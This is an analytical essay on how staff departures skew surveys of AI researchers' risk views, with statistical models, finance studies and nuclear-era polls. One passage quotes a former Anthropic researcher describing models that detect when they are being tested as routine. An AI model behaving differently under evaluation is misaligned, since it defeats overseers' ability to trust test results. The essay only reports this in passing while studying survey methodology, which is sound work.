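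Coxon and Robinson both signed in July and had resigned by early October. Researchers could follow the 867 signers who gave their names and compare their departure rate with that of colleagues in similar jobs who didn't sign. No AI company seems to have published such a study. Two known departures are too few to estimate a rate, and some of the other signers have probably left without announcing it.

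### Moving to a rival

Goldman named ten people who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including Sutskever and Leike. Two years later, the first day's list of signatures showed Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov at Anthropic and John Schulman at Thinking Machines. Jeffrey Wu had also joined Anthropic but later left, and Sutskever had founded Safe Superintelligence. So at least seven of the ten went on to work at another AI developer.

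Moves like these can change the share of worried staff at each company without changing it across the industry. Suppose two companies each have 100 engineers, 30 of them worried, and 15 worried engineers move from the first to the second. The worried share falls to 18% at the first company and rises to 39% at the second, but stays at 30% across the two. If the 15 had left the field instead, the share across both companies would have fallen to 24%.

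A survey of the whole industry would therefore miss Coxon but not Leike. A survey of OpenAI alone would miss both and make the field look calmer than it was. A survey of Anthropic alone would overstate the field's worry, because some of the worried staff it counted would have come from OpenAI.

This sorting still matters for safety, even though the average stays the same. If an accident is most likely at the least careful company, worried people are most useful there, but they are also most likely to leave it. Hirschman's railway had the same problem when its angriest customers switched to lorries. A company full of worried people also doesn't necessarily slow down. According to 不懂经, Wu said that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks and stressed AI's benefits, while Anthropic stressed the dangers and its competitors' irresponsibility. Both companies concluded that they should keep building.

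Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided the public resignations that embarrassed OpenAI. If worried people left at the same rate everywhere, Anthropic should have lost more of them, since Coxon's comparison suggests that its staff were more worried to begin with. People may be less likely to leave where their colleagues share their fears, as Schneider's theory about misfits predicts. Or worried people who had already rejected OpenAI may have had fewer companies left to try.

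Some leavers also come back. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026, the same week as the uproar over Coxon's post. He wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if companies built it without more robust alignment, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported. Anyone who counted his departure as a loss to OpenAI would now have to count him as one of its most powerful insiders.

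### Other reasons to leave, and to join

Resignations over safety are only part of the turnover among AI researchers, who change jobs often. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes a small group of sought-after people moving between the same few companies for pay, computing power or more say in what gets built. Within about a month, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies went public. Others thought AI might soon do much of their work and wanted to earn as much as they could first.

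If confident people leave for these reasons as often as worried people leave over safety, turnover won't change the average opinion. Shares, like pensions, can also delay a worried engineer's departure and obscure the reason for it.

Health reasons are harder to separate from alarm. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, saying the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused job. Within days there were reports that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, so fear of the technology evidently wasn't her reason. But *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental strain. It links such researchers' anxiety and burnout to studying AI's dangers. Personnel records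 might list such an absence as medical, as Thiokol's probably did for Boisjoly, even if alarm had caused the illness.

New staff may be less worried than the people they replace. A source told Axios that Amodei had expressed concern about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. This is a second-hand report of a private concern, but it somewhat supports the second premise of the survivorship argument, as does the forum researcher's remark that worried people refuse to join OpenAI. But Anthropic's reputation for caution presumably attracts worried recruits too.

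Recruitment matters a great deal because these companies grow so quickly. The same forum researcher wrote that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. In the earlier hiring model, where nobody arrives worried, if the company doubled every year, about 5% of surveyed staff would be worried with the unequal exit rates and only about 6% with equal ones.

If a third of the recruits arrived worried, the two figures would be 32% and 37%. In a company growing that fast, the opinions recruits bring with them affect the survey results far more than who quits.

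## What the confidence of those who remain is worth as evidence

The fourth premise of the survivorship argument is that the leavers' alarm is evidence about the danger. A simple model shows what would follow if this premise were true.

Suppose that a technology has a true level of danger, θ, which nobody can observe directly. Each insider forms an impression of it from the incidents she happens to see and the colleagues she happens to talk to. Some impressions are too high and some too low, and they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on θ, with a standard deviation of σ. Anyone whose impression is above a threshold, *t*, leaves. The others stay and answer a pollster honestly. Their average answer is

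θ − σ × φ(*a*)/Φ(*a*), where *a* = (*t* − θ)/σ.

Here *a* is the distance from the true danger up to the threshold, in standard deviations. Φ(*a*) is the share of people who stay, and φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*.

If the threshold is one standard deviation above the true danger, φ(*a*) is 0.242 and Φ(*a*) is 0.841. So 16% of the staff leave, and the stayers' average is 0.29 standard deviations too low. The leavers' average is 1.53 standard deviations too high, so interviewing only leavers would give a much less accurate estimate than polling only stayers.

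The table shows what happens at other levels of danger if the threshold stays at 1. All figures except the percentages are in standard deviations.

| True danger | Share who leave | Stayers' average | Leavers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | −1.06 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 16% | −0.29 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.47 | 2.29 |

When the danger rises from 0 to 1, half the staff leave, but the average impression of danger among those who stay rises by only 0.49. A further rise from 1 to 2 adds 0.27. The average can never pass 1, because anyone with a higher impression has left. A survey of stayers is therefore least sensitive to the danger when the danger is greatest. The stayers also agree with one another more as the danger grows, which could make their answers look more trustworthy.

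The exit rate doesn't have this weakness. Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown number. When 16% leave, the stayers' answers provide about 1.2 times as much information about the danger as the number of departures does. When half leave, the number of departures provides 3.5 times as much as the answers, and when 84% leave, about 14 times as much.

But those figures assume we know the threshold. If a new employer starts hiring, people may leave over milder worries than before. Suppose this lowers the threshold from 1 to 0 while the true danger stays at 0. Half the staff would leave, as they would if the danger had risen to 1 and the threshold had stayed at 1, but the stayers' average would fall to −0.80 instead of rising to 0.20. So when more people are leaving, the danger has probably grown if the remaining staff are more worried than before, and leaving has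 probably become easier if they are calmer.

The model also assumes that people's mistakes are independent. If everyone learned the same faulty theory of how reactors fail, their impressions would all be wrong in the same direction, and neither the survey nor the exit rate would reveal the error.

### Departures that came before trouble

Finance researchers have tested whether real departures carry information. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) studied 7,154 departures of independent directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it. Most directors leave for ordinary reasons, above all retirement, so the researchers used each director's age, other commitments and company performance to predict who would leave. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director's predicted chance of staying another year was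 above 75%. About 30% were surprises.

In the year after a director left unexpectedly, a company was about 25% more likely to have to correct its accounts because of irregularities, and 24% more likely to face a lawsuit for securities fraud. Expected departures predicted neither. Losing a good director might have caused the trouble, so the researchers also looked at directors who had died. Companies did no worse after those deaths, which suggests that the directors who left unexpectedly had foreseen trouble.

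However, the chance of such a correction rose only from about 1.6% to 2% after a surprise departure, so a departure was real but weak evidence that a correction would follow.

Ordinary employees' departures carry information too. *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns* (Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu, 2020) used LinkedIn profiles to track who joined and left about 1,000 large American companies. Betting on the companies that gained the most staff and against those that lost the most would have earned about 5% a year after adjusting for risk. Exits predicted share prices better than hiring did, and the movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers were the most informative. *Information of employee decisions and stock returns in the Korean stock market* (Bae and Kang, 2023) used pension records and also found that exits accounted for most of the effect.

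What employees say is also informative. *What Do Employees Know?*, a study of opinions posted on a social media platform, found that employees' average outlook for their company predicted bad news better than good news. According to Krueger (2020), the main finding of Green, Huang and colleagues (2019) was that companies whose online employer ratings improved went on to outperform those whose ratings fell. So it would be a mistake to dismiss staff surveys just because some people have left.

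All these studies are about money, which employees regularly practice judging. The departure of an engineer who fears a once-in-a-century accident may be a less reliable sign of danger.

### Temperament, politics and the public mood

A sceptic might reply that leavers know no more than their colleagues and are just more anxious or have different politics. People might suspect this of the GE engineers because they belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation.

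But an anxious temperament usually just lowers the threshold for leaving. A cautious engineer may leave over a small fire that her colleagues shrug off, but she would have stayed if there had been no fire. Suppose cautious people have a 10% chance of resigning from a safe plant and a 20% chance of resigning from a dangerous one, while calm people have chances of 0.5% and 3%. Danger then makes a cautious person twice as likely to resign and a calm person six times as likely. Both resignations are evidence of danger, but the less expected one is stronger evidence, as with the directors.

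Temperament also doesn't explain timing very well. If someone has been cautious all her life and worked at a company for ten years, something else must have changed before she left.

The change might have nothing to do with her employer, though. In *Reputation, Exposure, and Exit*, Baharad, Eckstein and colleagues (2026) studied resignations from American company boards after October 2017, when accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein set off the #MeToo movement. Resignations rose most at companies that had already filed more notices about directors and officers leaving. In the researchers' model, directors leave because they expect closer scrutiny, even if nothing has changed at their own company. They don't take the pattern as a sign that those companies were hiding more sexual misconduct, but they had no record of why anyone resigned, so they couldn't rule out that some directors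 knew of misconduct.

Alarm about AI could spread in the same way. If several researchers resign soon after a famous warning, they may have seen the same worrying results, or the public mood may have made it easier to act on doubts they already had.

### What changes after people leave

Someone who has given up a career has a strong motive to believe she was right to leave. Hirschman expected people to overlook an organisation's faults if they had sacrificed a lot to join it. Similarly, people who have sacrificed a lot to leave may exaggerate those faults. Others have a grievance against a manager, or work for a new employer that benefits when they criticise the old one. Jan Leike, for example, went from OpenAI to one of its main competitors.

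People who stay also have motives to play down the risks, including salaries and shares. We can't cancel one group's bias against the other's, because nobody has measured either. What people wrote before they left is more useful evidence. A memo from that time can't have been an attempt to justify leaving, and Boisjoly's warning about the shuttle's seals is convincing largely because he put it in writing six months before the accident.

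Someone who gives up money to leave is also more likely to be sincere. Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he might have gained from damaging a competitor, but he criticised both companies. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

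Another objection is that leavers stop learning about the work. Someone who left an AI company in 2024 has not worked with its 2026 models, and an engineer who resigned over a faulty valve may never hear that her colleagues replaced it. This is a good reason to trust stayers more as time passes. In the model, suppose that 16% leave after the first year and the stayers then gather three more years of impressions, each as reliable as the first. If they average all four years, their bias shrinks from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.07, because the departures skewed only the first year's impressions.

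This works only if nobody leaves after the first year. If each year's new evidence alarms a few more people into quitting, the bias keeps returning. If stayers say the company has fixed a fault, an outsider can ask to see the repair.

### Which group knows more

The best-informed people may also be the ones who stay. Suppose that half the staff are experts whose impressions of the danger have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half are novices whose impressions have a standard deviation of 2. If everyone has the same threshold for leaving, and the true danger is one unit below it, only 2% of the experts leave, compared with 31% of the novices. So 93% of the leavers are novices who overestimated the danger.

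If the true danger is one unit above the threshold, the position reverses. Now 98% of the experts leave and 69% of the novices do, and 93% of the people who stay are novices. So we can't settle in advance whether leavers or stayers are better informed. If experts are leaving faster than novices, that is itself a sign of danger. (The contrast would be weaker if novices knew how unreliable their impressions were and hesitated to act on them.)

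Salib overlooked this when he considered the departures from OpenAI in 2024. He thought that either the company had turned away from safety or "all of those people are delusional". In the model, 16% of a sane staff leave even though the danger is below the threshold, because they honestly overestimated it. But error is a poor explanation when the people leaving are the company's leading experts on the problem, as Leike and Ilya Sutskever were.

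Experts may also stay even though they are alarmed, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did at Anthropic. In a post that Nolan quotes, Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A company that cited such experts' continued employment as a sign of confidence would misrepresent them.

Stayers can also mislead one another. *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010) models a group of people who each learn privately whether it is worth staying, and who can see when others leave but not what they know. Each period without a departure is good news for those who remain. For long stretches hardly anyone leaves, because seeing others stay offsets each person's own growing doubts. When someone does leave, the rest become more pessimistic, and several more may follow in a wave. In the model, people who ought to leave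 stay too long. An earlier version, Murto and Välimäki's *Experimentation and Observational Learning in a Market with Exit*, has a similar result for firms in a bad market.

If engineers behave like this, the confidence of 500 who stay is weaker evidence than 500 separate judgements, because each is partly relying on the other 499. Many may also have private doubts even during a long period without resignations. Unlike the people in the model, engineers can ask each other what they think, but Thiokol's engineers and the NRC's staff often kept their worries from the people who needed to hear them.

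### How far one resignation should move an outsider

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a field is dangerous. She picks one engineer and watches him for a year. He has a 1% chance of resigning in alarm if the field is safe and a 3% chance if it is dangerous. If he does resign in alarm, then by Bayes' rule her odds that the field is dangerous triple, from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%.

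The table shows how this changes with what she learns. She starts at 20% in every row, and all the chances of resigning are invented.

| What the outsider learns | Chance in a safe field | Chance in a dangerous field | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer she picked resigned in alarm | 1% | 3% | 43% |
| He resigned, reason unknown, and 4% a year leave for other reasons | 5% | 7% | 26% |
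| He resigned, reason unknown, and 15% a year leave for other reasons | 16% | 18% | 22% |
| At least one member of a team of 20 resigned in alarm | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| At least one of 1,000 staff resigned in alarm | almost 100% | almost 100% | 20% |
| Nobody in the team of 20 resigned in alarm | 82% | 54% | 14% |

An unexplained resignation means little when people often leave for other reasons. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (2025) reports that between 1.8% and 5.3% of staff resigned each year from 2016 to 2024 at one employer of about 13,000 people. AI companies lose people much faster. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67% (Fortune, 2025). Axios counted four co-founders who had left Thinking Machines within a year. An outsider who hears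 only that someone has left such a company should hardly change her view of the risks.

A believable explanation would take her back to the first row, but only if she had picked the engineer in advance. Usually she reads about a resignation because it was alarming. In a field with 1,000 staff, about ten people a year would resign in alarm even if the field were safe, so she could expect to read about one such resignation whether or not it was safe. She therefore learns nothing about the field's safety from the news that somebody has resigned in alarm. She would need to know whether there had been about ten such resignations or about 30, and newspapers are a poor source for that count. Fahlenbrach and colleagues decided against using press reports of directors' departures because reporters cover few departures and favour the best-known directors.

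A second resignation adds less if the first one prompted it. If two engineers she had picked resigned in alarm independently, she could triple the odds twice and reach 69%. But if the second would have followed his friend out of a safe field as readily as a dangerous one, she should stay at 43%. Advisory Board's *When an employee leaves, will others follow?* (2023) describes research at a large retailer that found that departures, including layoffs, tended to lead to more.

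The last row of the table gives the argument for trusting those who remain. If 20 people could all have resigned and none did, the outsider has some reason to be reassured. Her reassurance depends on the same figures as her alarm would if some had resigned. If pensions or loyalty would have kept all 20 in their jobs even in a dangerous field, their staying is not evidence that the field is safe.

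Nobody knows the real chances for engineers. A director's surprise departure raised the chance of trouble by about a quarter. If an alarmed resignation were only about as informative, the outsider should raise their estimate from 20% to roughly 24%.

### Signs that a leaver knew something

An outsider can often do better than assume a probability, by looking at what the leaver said and who else left. These observations would suggest that people left because of what they knew:

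- A leaver made a specific claim that others could check, and it turned out to be true. A prediction that a certain pipe will crack within two years is much better than a warning that something will go wrong.
- She had raised the same problem in writing before she had any reason to justify leaving.
- People with different politics, who had not planned it together, left over the same problem.
- Most of the leavers had worked on the part they were worried about, while equally cautious people in other departments stayed.
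- Colleagues who stayed, and had nothing to gain by it, confirmed the facts.
- Departures slowed after the company fixed the fault.

A leaver is more likely to differ in outlook from those who stayed if she relied on facts that everyone already knew, held the same views before she joined, or would have objected to any company doing the same work.

Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power passes part of this test, because OpenAI's own records would show whether he was right. If he was, that would be evidence that OpenAI had neglected its safety research, but not of how dangerous the technology was.

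Coxon's case is closer to a difference of outlook. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described models that detect when someone is testing them as "just a daily fact" of the work. Other researchers can check that claim, but people who stayed knew about it too. His judgement of those facts still deserves as much weight as that of a colleague with the same experience who stayed.

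## How surveys of current staff mislead and how to correct them

A survey of Anthropic's staff in October 2026 would have collected that colleague's judgement and missed Coxon's. A survey can also miss worried people who are still employed, because they don't reply or don't admit that they are worried.

In the company that began with 40 worried engineers out of 100, departures and unequal response rates together reduced the worried share of replies to 28%, or 14 people out of 50. If half of those 14 hid their worry, the published figure would be 14%, about a third of the original 40%.

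### Who is on the list

American surveys about nuclear power in the 1980s show how much results depend on the sampling frame. In *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter describe a questionnaire they mailed in October 1980 to 472 people, including industry executives, financiers, regulators, members of Congress, outside experts and the heads of antinuclear groups; 58% replied. Among the outside experts, who included key scientists at the national laboratories, 95% supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. All the antinuclear leaders wanted to halt it.

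Cohen and Lichter wrote to the people who mattered most to nuclear policy at the time, and stressed that they hadn't sampled from a larger pool. The answers are therefore good evidence of what powerful people thought in 1980, but weaker evidence of what reactor engineers thought. An engineer who had quit over safety would have received the questionnaire only if she had since become influential in some other way. If she had done that by running an antinuclear group, Cohen and Lichter would have counted her among the activists, and her dissent wouldn't have made the experts look less united.

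Other polls included scientists who did not work with reactors. The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books* repeats figures that the physicist Bernard Cohen cited in a book defending nuclear power: 89% of scientists favoured it, as did 95% of those in energy-related fields. If the rest opposed it, opposition was about half as common in the energy fields as among scientists generally. The energy scientists may have understood nuclear power better, or people who disliked it may have avoided those fields or left them.

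Robert Lichter and Stanley Rothman drew another list, of 1,000 leading scientists and engineers, at random from Who's Who. In *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, written for The Christian Science Monitor just after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they report that the experts they had polled endorsed the safety of American plants by about six to one.

A survey that samples from a reference book instead of a payroll can include people who have resigned, because they don't usually lose their entry. But the book lists only eminent people, and most of them have never worked on a reactor. *Politics and scientific expertise*, a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Adding life scientists to a sample could therefore raise the average level of worry even if nobody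 had ever left a job over safety.

Lichter and Rothman also studied which scientists the public heard from. Antinuclear scientists tended to publish less in academic journals than their colleagues and wrote far more often for a general audience. Among experts cited in the news, critics of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in newsmagazines and five to one on television. Counting critics in the news to make up for people who had left the field would therefore have given a far less accurate picture of scientific opinion than the polls did.

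Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that journalists' politics influenced coverage of nuclear energy, and that some of the concern about risk among elite groups expressed broader criticisms of American society. Even if they were right about elites in general, an engineer who objects to a particular containment structure may be doing so for purely technical reasons.

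Researchers who survey AI experts often build their contact lists from published papers. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. About 15%, or 2,778 people, responded. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

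This list still included someone who published a paper at an AI company in 2022 and resigned the next spring, although an invitation sent to her old work address might not have reached her. It left out someone who gave up research in 2020. It also included many academics who had never worked at an AI company and omitted company staff who don't publish. If worried AI researchers, like the antinuclear scientists, publish fewer papers than their colleagues, a list of authors will undercount them even before anyone resigns.

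Anthropic polled its current staff, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with those of American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, 1,334 employees from all departments answered between 9 and 12 August.

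Coxon was presumably still employed there then and could have taken part. The August answers are a good guide to what the company's staff expected AI to be able to do, but the researchers didn't weight them, so departments with high response rates count for more than their share.

The survey is much less useful for measuring how dangerous the staff thought AI was, because its main questions were about capabilities, productivity and jobs. An employee who expects AI to win Nobel prizes may be delighted or terrified by the prospect. Coxon also had high expectations of AI, and they were part of his reason for leaving.

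### Who answers

Pollsters know little about people who don't reply. Spitzmüller and Glenn (2006), in *Organizational survey response*, review the methods researchers have tried for studying them. One is to compare people who reply late with people who reply on time, but late repliers may not resemble people who never reply. Researchers can also contact people who never replied and ask why. Many say they had no time or the questionnaire got lost. As Spitzmüller and Glenn point out, people are unlikely to tell the survey team that they found the topic boring or disagreed with the survey's premises.

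Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues (2000), in *Employee attitude surveys*, studied 194 employees from a wide variety of organisations. Those who would refuse to answer an employee survey were more likely than the others to intend to quit. They were also less committed to their organisation and less satisfied with their supervisors and jobs, though not significantly less satisfied with their pay. They tended to think their organisation handled survey data badly, for instance by not acting on it. So some of the staff who don't answer this year's survey may have left by next year.

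But this study measured what people said they would do. All 194 had agreed to answer questions about refusing surveys, so the most determined refusers were probably not among them.

A 2003 study by Rogelberg and another group of colleagues tracked whether 405 people actually answered a survey, using a method called population profiling. Researchers give out a questionnaire in a setting such as a class, where nearly everyone fills it in, and some weeks later send the same people a second one that seems unrelated. Researchers can then use the first questionnaire to see what those who ignored the second were like. Only about 15% deliberately refused, and they were less satisfied than the people who answered. The other nonrespondents had meant to reply but never did, and they had much the same attitudes as respondents.

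These results are reassuring, but Spitzmüller and Glenn note that the participants were students answering questions about their university. Students who dislike their university, unlike staff who dislike their employer, don't have to worry that a manager will read their answers.

If employees behave in the same way, the survey's error is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of staff who deliberately refuse. Then

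true worried share − surveyed worried share = *a* × (worried share of refusers − worried share of everyone else).

Suppose that 15% of staff refuse to answer a survey, and that 60% of the refusers are worried, compared with 30% of everyone else. The true share of worried staff is 34.5%, but the survey finds 30% because it misses the refusers. An employer who reminds forgetful staff until 85% of all staff have answered gets the same 30%, on average, as one who stops at 15%. A high response rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks if everyone still missing refused on purpose, and a survey with a low response rate can still be useful if most of the missing people just forgot.

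The best evidence about real employees comes from a large electronics company that invited its staff to answer the same survey four years running. Mueller, Voelkle and Hattrup (2011), in *On the relationship between job satisfaction and non‐response in employee attitude surveys*, found that the odds of answering were more than twice as high for people who had answered the year before. More satisfied employees were also more likely to answer a year later, and satisfaction with supervisors had an additional effect. Satisfaction was known only for people who had answered at least once, so the findings don't cover employees who never answer.

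If employees who refuse to answer a survey are also more likely to quit, the response rate can rise because they leave. Suppose that 85 of 100 employees reply and 15 refuse. Over the next year, ten of the refusers resign and nobody else does. The response rate rises from 85% to 94%, and the employer may conclude that staff have come to trust the survey.

These studies all measured satisfaction and commitment rather than alarm, which may affect response rates differently. An engineer who is unhappy with her supervisor may ignore a questionnaire, while one who thinks her company is about to cause a catastrophe may be glad to answer it. A survey advertised as about the dangers of AI could therefore attract more worried people than calm ones. Pollsters can reduce this problem by describing the topic vaguely in the invitation, or by adding a few questions about risk to a general survey that staff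 already take.

### What people admit

Employees who reply may still protect themselves by skipping questions. Spitzmüller and Glenn cite studies of sensitive topics, such as drug use and depression, in which people left more questions blank when a survey was confidential than when it was anonymous. Researchers running a confidential survey can find out who gave each answer but promise not to tell, whereas in an anonymous survey they can't find out. People who trust their organisation only somewhat may answer most questions but skip those that could identify them.

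Blank answers are hard to interpret because someone who skipped a question might have been unsure, short of time or unwilling to say. Anthropic's employees could skip survey questions but had no "don't know" option, and the analysts used 1,093 of the 1,334 sets of answers in their economic model.

Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. According to the Korean summary, the analysts left those people out of the percentages. So the 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were 39% of people with an opinion, or between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Counting everyone widens the gap between the public and Anthropic's staff a little, but how analysts treat "don't know" answers could matter more in a survey where the two groups were closer.

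One way to get honest answers is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In a simple version, each engineer tosses a coin where nobody else can see it. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever she thinks. If it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she is worried. A manager who saw her "yes" would not know whether she was worried or the coin had landed heads.

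If *w* is the true share of respondents who are worried, the expected share of "yes" answers is ½ + ½*w*. So if 62% say yes, the pollster can estimate that 24% are worried.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, the 95% margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully, so the method suits a large company better than a safety team of 20. Some people may also refuse to say "yes" even when the coin flip requires it, which would make the estimate too low.

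How a pollster words the question can matter as much as whether people answer it honestly. Cohen and Lichter compared their decision makers with 279 energy scientists from another survey. About 95% of the scientists supported nuclear power, yet about one in five found its risks unacceptable. So at least about 15% supported nuclear power despite finding its risks unacceptable, perhaps because they wanted to develop it slowly or thought that people would make it safer. From the same survey, a newspaper could have reported that 5% of energy scientists had doubts or that 20% did.

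### Tracing everyone who was there at the start

A survey of current staff misses the opinions of people who have left, however good its questions are. To include those people, researchers need to start with everyone employed on a particular date and find out what happened to each of them, as epidemiologists did with the autoworkers.

Suppose 1,000 people worked for a company three years ago and 600 of them still do. All 600 answer a survey, and 15% of them, or 90 people, are worried. Nobody knows what the other 400 think. If none of the leavers is worried, 90 of the original 1,000 are, or 9%. If all of the leavers are worried, the total is 490, or 49%.

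These are worst-case bounds, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for missing data. The range is wide, but it requires no assumptions about the leavers, and it still rules out some claims, such as that most of the original staff were worried. A reader can also work backwards. For 30% of the whole cohort to be worried, 210 of the 400 leavers (52.5%) would have to be worried, and the reader can judge whether that seems likely.

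The table shows how the range changes with the information available. In the rows where leavers answer, 45% of those who do are worried.

| Who answers | Worried share of the original 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 360 of the 600 stayers, no leavers | 5% to 69% |
| All 600 stayers, no leavers | 9% to 49% |
| All 600 stayers, 200 of the 400 leavers | 18% to 38% |
| All 600 stayers, all 400 leavers | 27% |

The first row assumes that 54 of the 360 (15%) are worried. The remaining 640 could all be calm or all be worried, so the range is 64 percentage points wide. A newspaper would probably report the result as "15% of staff are worried".

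Each extra response, from a stayer or a leaver, narrows the range by a tenth of a percentage point. Assuming that leavers are at least as worried as stayers also narrows it, by raising the lowest possible figure in the second row from 9% to 15%. But that is roughly what the survivorship argument claims, so a researcher testing the argument can't assume it.

Researchers can save a lot of work by choosing leavers at random. Suppose they pick 80 of the 400, reach all of them, and find that 36 are worried. They can then estimate that 45% of all the leavers are worried, give or take about ten percentage points, and that 27% of the original staff are, give or take four. The range from 200 leavers who volunteered would be much wider, because volunteers may be unlike the others. If 20 of the 80 can't be found, and 27 of the remaining 60 are worried, the bounds on the worried share of the original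 staff run from 22.5% to 32.5%, before allowing for sampling error. Tracing a small random sample is a better use of the budget than posting an open invitation to former staff.

An entry cohort, such as everyone who joined in 2022, is better than a list of everyone employed on a given date for finding out how experience of the work affects people's opinions. A list of staff employed on 1 January 2024 leaves out people who joined in 2022 and quit in 2023.

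Surveying everyone today also shows only their current views. Someone who left may have become worried only afterwards, perhaps because of something she read. Only an earlier survey of the same people could show whether the worry came before the departure. Anthropic's August survey could have served this purpose if it had included a question about catastrophe and someone had recorded who gave which answer.

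Keeping such a record means giving up anonymity. Spitzmüller and Glenn suggest that an independent team should hold the information that links answers to people, and that the employer should have no access to it. Staff would have to believe that the employer has no access, and those with the most to fear are the least likely to believe it.

### Weighting the stayers

If researchers can't find the leavers, they can try to make the stayers stand in for them. Suppose that engineers of a certain kind had a one in four chance of staying. Each one who stayed then represents four from the original group, herself and three who left, so the researchers count her answer four times. In general, if person *i* had a probability *s*ᵢ of staying and gives the answer *z*ᵢ (1 for worried and 0 for unworried), the weighted estimate is

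Σ(*z*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/*s*ᵢ),

where the sums run over the people who stayed.

Suppose the 1,000 employees in the example were 400 researchers and 600 people in other jobs. Only 100 of the researchers stayed, and 40 of them are worried. Of the others, 500 stayed, and 50 of those are worried. The unweighted figure is 90 out of 600, or 15%. Weighting counts each remaining researcher four times and each of the other remaining employees 1.2 times, so the number of worried people becomes 160 + 60, or 220 out of 1,000, and the estimate rises to 22%.

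The weighted estimate is closer to the truth, but it is still too low if 45% of the leavers were worried, because the right figure would then be 27%. The weights correct for researchers, who worry more, leaving at a higher rate than other staff, but not for worried researchers leaving at a higher rate than calm ones. The calculation assumes that 40% of the researchers who left were worried, the same share as among those who stayed, but the true figure might be 55%.

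Adding age, seniority and pay to the calculation would help only if they accounted for the remaining difference. Similar details weren't enough for the autoworkers, even with g-methods. A staff survey needs a record of how worried each person was before anyone left.

Researchers who have an earlier survey can include worry itself in the weights. If a third of the people who were worried in the first round stayed, each one who stayed counts three times. The researchers can then ask a new question, such as whether the government should regulate the technology, and estimate how the original staff would have answered. They still have to assume that worried people who left would give the same answers as worried people who stayed. That could be wrong if the leavers were more worried than a yes-or-no question could show.

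If a company dissolves a team and every member leaves, weighting can't recover their opinions either, because the survey has no answers from them to weight. When only a few people remain, their answers count so heavily that one person's mood can change the result. Even in the example, the 600 weighted answers are only about as precise as 430 unweighted ones.

### Asking people who have left

Exit interviews, which many employers already hold, are a poor way to find out why people resign. In 1969 the psychologists Lefkowitz and Katz compared the reasons employees gave in exit interviews with those they gave in a later questionnaire, and found that the two often differed.

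Zarandona and Camuso (1985) found that 38% of leavers blamed pay and benefits in their exit interviews, while 4% blamed their supervisors. Eighteen months later, 12% of the same leavers blamed pay and benefits, and 24% blamed their supervisors.

The obvious explanation is that people who still need a reference don't want to criticise their boss, and pay is a safe thing to complain about. But the later answers aren't necessarily the true ones, because in 18 months people can forget what first made them look for another job, or talk themselves into a better story about it. When the two answers agree, we can be more confident in both.

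Researchers should ask people who have left exactly the same question they ask current staff, such as how likely they think a catastrophe is, and ask separately why they left. Only the first answer is needed to correct the average, but the second helps show whether alarm caused the departures. Someone who is terrified of the technology but left because her husband found a job in another city should count as a worried member of the cohort. If researchers ask only why she left, they will record a family move.

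An outside organisation is more likely than the employer to get frank answers. Spitzmüller and Glenn report that when researchers emailed people who had deliberately not answered a survey to ask why, those who replied were often hostile to the organisation behind the survey. A university or a professional society might do better with them. But an outsider doesn't have the staff list, and a company may be unable or unwilling to share former employees' home addresses.

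The company could forward the invitations itself, so that the pollster never learns the names of people who don't reply and the company never sees the answers. The pollster would have to trust the company to contact everyone, including its critics. Or researchers could build their own list from professional networking sites and old papers. This doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, but it misses people without a public profile, including some who have done secret work.

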